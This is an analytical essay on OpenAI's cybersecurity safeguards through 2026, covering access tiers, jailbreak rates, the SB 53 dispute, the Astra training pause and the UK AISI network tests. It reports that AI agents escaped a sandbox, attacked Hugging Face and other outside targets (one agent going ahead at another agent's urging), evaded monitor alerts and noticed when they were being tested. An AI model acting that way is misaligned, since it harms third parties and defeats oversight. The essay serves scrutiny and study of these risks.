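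Anthropic started with a narrower release. A week before GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared, it unveiled Mythos Preview and restricted the model to vetted users through a program called Project Glasswing, as SecureWorld reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). Anthropic was withholding its most capable model from the public, whereas OpenAI had already released GPT-5.4 and was restricting only a more permissive version with some extra skills. Anthropic's approach left fewer accounts to vet and monitor and gave attackers no public version to jailbreak, but most defenders had to do without the model.

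By the autumn the two approaches looked more alike. Anthropic rebuilt its Cyber Verification Program around three tiers of access in October, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group first. Google also gave vetted defenders early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model.

A broad Blue tier and a narrow Red tier seem reasonable. In OpenAI's test, an impostor with Blue access but without a jailbreak would have gotten answers to almost none of the advanced requests. An impostor with Red access would have gotten answers to 95% of them, so a vetting mistake matters much more for Red. The case for a broad Blue tier is weaker with models more capable than Sol, because an attacker would gain more from a successful jailbreak.

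### The Frontier Risk Council

In December 2025 OpenAI said it would set up a Frontier Risk Council to advise on the boundary between useful, responsible capability and potential misuse. Its members would be experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with OpenAI's teams. OpenAI would apply what it learned from them to its evaluations and safeguards. The council would start with cybersecurity and later expand into other areas of frontier capability, which OpenAI didn't specify.

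The council's announced role was purely advisory. OpenAI didn't give it power to block a release and didn't promise to publish its advice. Techzine's *OpenAI warns of cyber risks posed by new AI models* described the council's role as central, a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's post.

OpenAI promised to "share more on the council soon". A year later, there appears to be no public information about its members, meetings or advice. The company's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has a section on external experts, but it doesn't name the council. The council may still exist, since advisers can work in private and security specialists may have good reasons to do so.

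OpenAI has been more open about other outside experts. In October 2025 it named the members of its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which advises on ChatGPT's effects on users. In November 2026 it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and publication. This is more demanding scrutiny than advice, but evaluating whether a safeguard works is different from deciding which requests it should block.

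OpenAI did take outside views on access. It said in May that conversations with security leaders in government and business had informed its approach, and in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber addressed feedback from researchers who had met too many refusals. Those researchers had an interest in a more permissive model. It isn't publicly known whether anyone on the council considered requests like the one for the cookie tool, or what they advised.

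## How the safeguards fared when models reached High and Critical

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold. It applied the High safeguards as a precaution because the model had passed the marks OpenAI had set on all three cyber tests.

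### A rating without proof

The strongest evidence for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High came from the Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated networks. The model completed 12 of the 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. It did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on capture-the-flag challenges. OpenAI had kept the older model below High for lack of consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on that benchmark and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be chance.

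Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. The model solved none of the challenges, so "precaution" seems a fair description of the rating.

The system card also gives figures for how well the safeguards worked, which OpenAI had not given in December. A fast filter picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model judged whether they were dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught 78% of the risky prompts and 89% of the risky responses. About three-quarters of the responses it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI warned that so many false alarms could delay finding real attackers.

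Hired red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (methods that work on many different requests) and found six that worked on every test request. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, this jailbreak got prohibited help on 78% of the requests in a test set.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that its account monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it would patch those it learned about. This is a reasonable answer to the risk from an attacker who needs 200 tries, but it is less reassuring if a jailbreak works the first time.

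### The dispute over California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the watchdog group the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have implemented the misalignment safeguards its framework requires for large-scale internal use of a model rated High.

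OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

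OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, since a model that can't stay on track for long is less likely to carry out a long act of sabotage. But the company admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. It had also applied a stricter standard to cyber capability, where it triggered the safeguards if it couldn't rule out High. According to the system card, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. That makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out, though it doesn't prove it.

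The timing is also awkward for OpenAI, which published its clarification in the system card for the disputed release instead of amending the framework first. Fines under SB 53 could run into millions of dollars. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

OpenAI monitored GPT-5.3-Codex inside the company, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard against internal risks.

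### The Hugging Face incident

In April, OpenAI wrote that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be sufficient for its upcoming, more powerful models, except those trained to be more permissive in security work. It expected to need broader defences "over the long term", but within four months it paused training to build some of them.

In July, several OpenAI models escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

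The models attacked an outside company without being told to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were mostly looking for answers to test problems they couldn't solve. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. One agent reasoned that its instructions didn't cover real outside systems but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead, while some agents refused to take part.

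Much of the December plan did not help in this case, because refusals, identity checks and account monitoring are meant to stop a person with bad intentions, and here the person was an OpenAI employee running a legitimate test. OpenAI had already written in February that its cyber preparations had focused mainly on misuse, and that a High model with a tendency to sabotage or escape might plausibly succeed.

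OpenAI had good reason to reduce the safeguards, since a model that refuses to hack won't show how well it can hack. But testers can turn off refusals and keep the monitoring on. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but hadn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved those monitors using what it had learned from the incident.

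People missed warnings as well. An OpenAI team had noticed agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. The alert that led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, the April expectation may have been right about the models OpenAI had released by then. But the expectation did not cover models OpenAI was still training and testing, which can do damage before any customer has access to them.

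### Astra and the pause

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. The company stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official who said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

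OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

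OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its test and training runs takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models themselves, though it says the figure varies a lot between runs.

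The pause was narrower than the halt in development that the framework requires for a Critical model, because smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September, in a post that also announced its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The company deserves credit for acting before it was sure of the rating. But if it formally rates a model Critical only once the safeguards are ready, the commitment to halt will never take full effect.

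### The evidence for Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Since the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published vulnerabilities. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In assessments led by human experts, it also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

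Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports similar gains. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These results show a large increase in ability, but they don't quite meet the zero-day part of the Critical definition, which requires success against *many* hardened systems without human help. OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in any detail. It also summarised the threshold as working without a person "guiding each step", which would allow some human help. The failure on Irregular's elite challenges suggests that the best-defended targets were still too difficult, at least in that test. Still, overrating a model's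 ability is safer than underrating it, and OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published.

### What the 8.5% means

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and Daybreak Blue customers were to follow. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

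Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5%, nearly five times less than GPT-5.6 Sol's 41%.

OpenAI presented the 8.5% as an improvement to the model itself, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says its jailbreak evaluations leave out the filters and other safeguards used in production. The figure therefore doesn't mean that one attack in twelve would succeed against the public product. It also doesn't show how often ordinary users get prohibited help, because the requests were attempts to break the model. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer.

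However, attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the failures may come from a few techniques that work nearly every time. Anyone who learned one of these could keep using it until OpenAI found out. Refusals alone therefore can't protect a Critical model, and a lot depends on the filters and account monitoring behind them.

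The comparison with Sol may also make Astra look more robust than it is. The system card describes jailbreak prompts that OpenAI had designed to defeat earlier models, so Sol would do worse on them. If the 91.5% comes from a similar set, new attacks aimed at Astra could lower that figure.

### Better behaviour, but harder to monitor

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what happened at Hugging Face. It planted easier but forbidden targets around very hard hacking problems, much as it later did when testing GPT-6 Cyber. Astra never attacked the forbidden targets, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in more than half of the tests.

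Before the release, AISI simulated difficult security tests in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, using tricks such as fake identities. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but someone setting up a test may not think to forbid every outside target.

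In these runs, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might act differently with real systems. The same problem weakens the evidence from tests where Astra behaved well. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

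Monitoring should help where tests can't settle the question, but Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. It also has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters, Astra complied 61% of the time and Sol 16% for reasoning of about a thousand tokens (word fragments). A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to hide a plan.

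When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and conceal it, the model sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that pages the security team, but it almost never escaped a more sensitive monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors in these tests, so the results don't show that it would try to do so unprompted.

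Chain-of-thought monitoring was one of the main protections OpenAI expanded after July. The company now also monitors all of Astra's tool use for customers, at significant cost. It says that model alignment is its primary protection and that, without new evidence of alignment, it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit, which it hasn't published.

### The UK tests and outside assessors

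On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute had spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

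GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had also rated Critical at its November release, broke into the network in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't test OpenAI's December 2025 claim that defended environments would easily catch long-running attacks.

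In the test, a few hundred dollars' worth of computing was enough to break into a network built to good security standards when the safeguards were absent. A small criminal gang could afford that. OpenAI's safeguards also cover only its own models, and the company wrote in August that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. In April, the best result on AISI's networks had been a first success against a small, weakly defended one. The progress since then lends weight to the October blueprint's warning that defenders' head start would be brief.

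Outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI for many of the most important figures, including the refusal rate and the estimate that its current monitors would have caught the July intrusion in time. The embedded assessors that OpenAI named in November could check such claims if OpenAI gives them enough access and they can publish unfavourable results.
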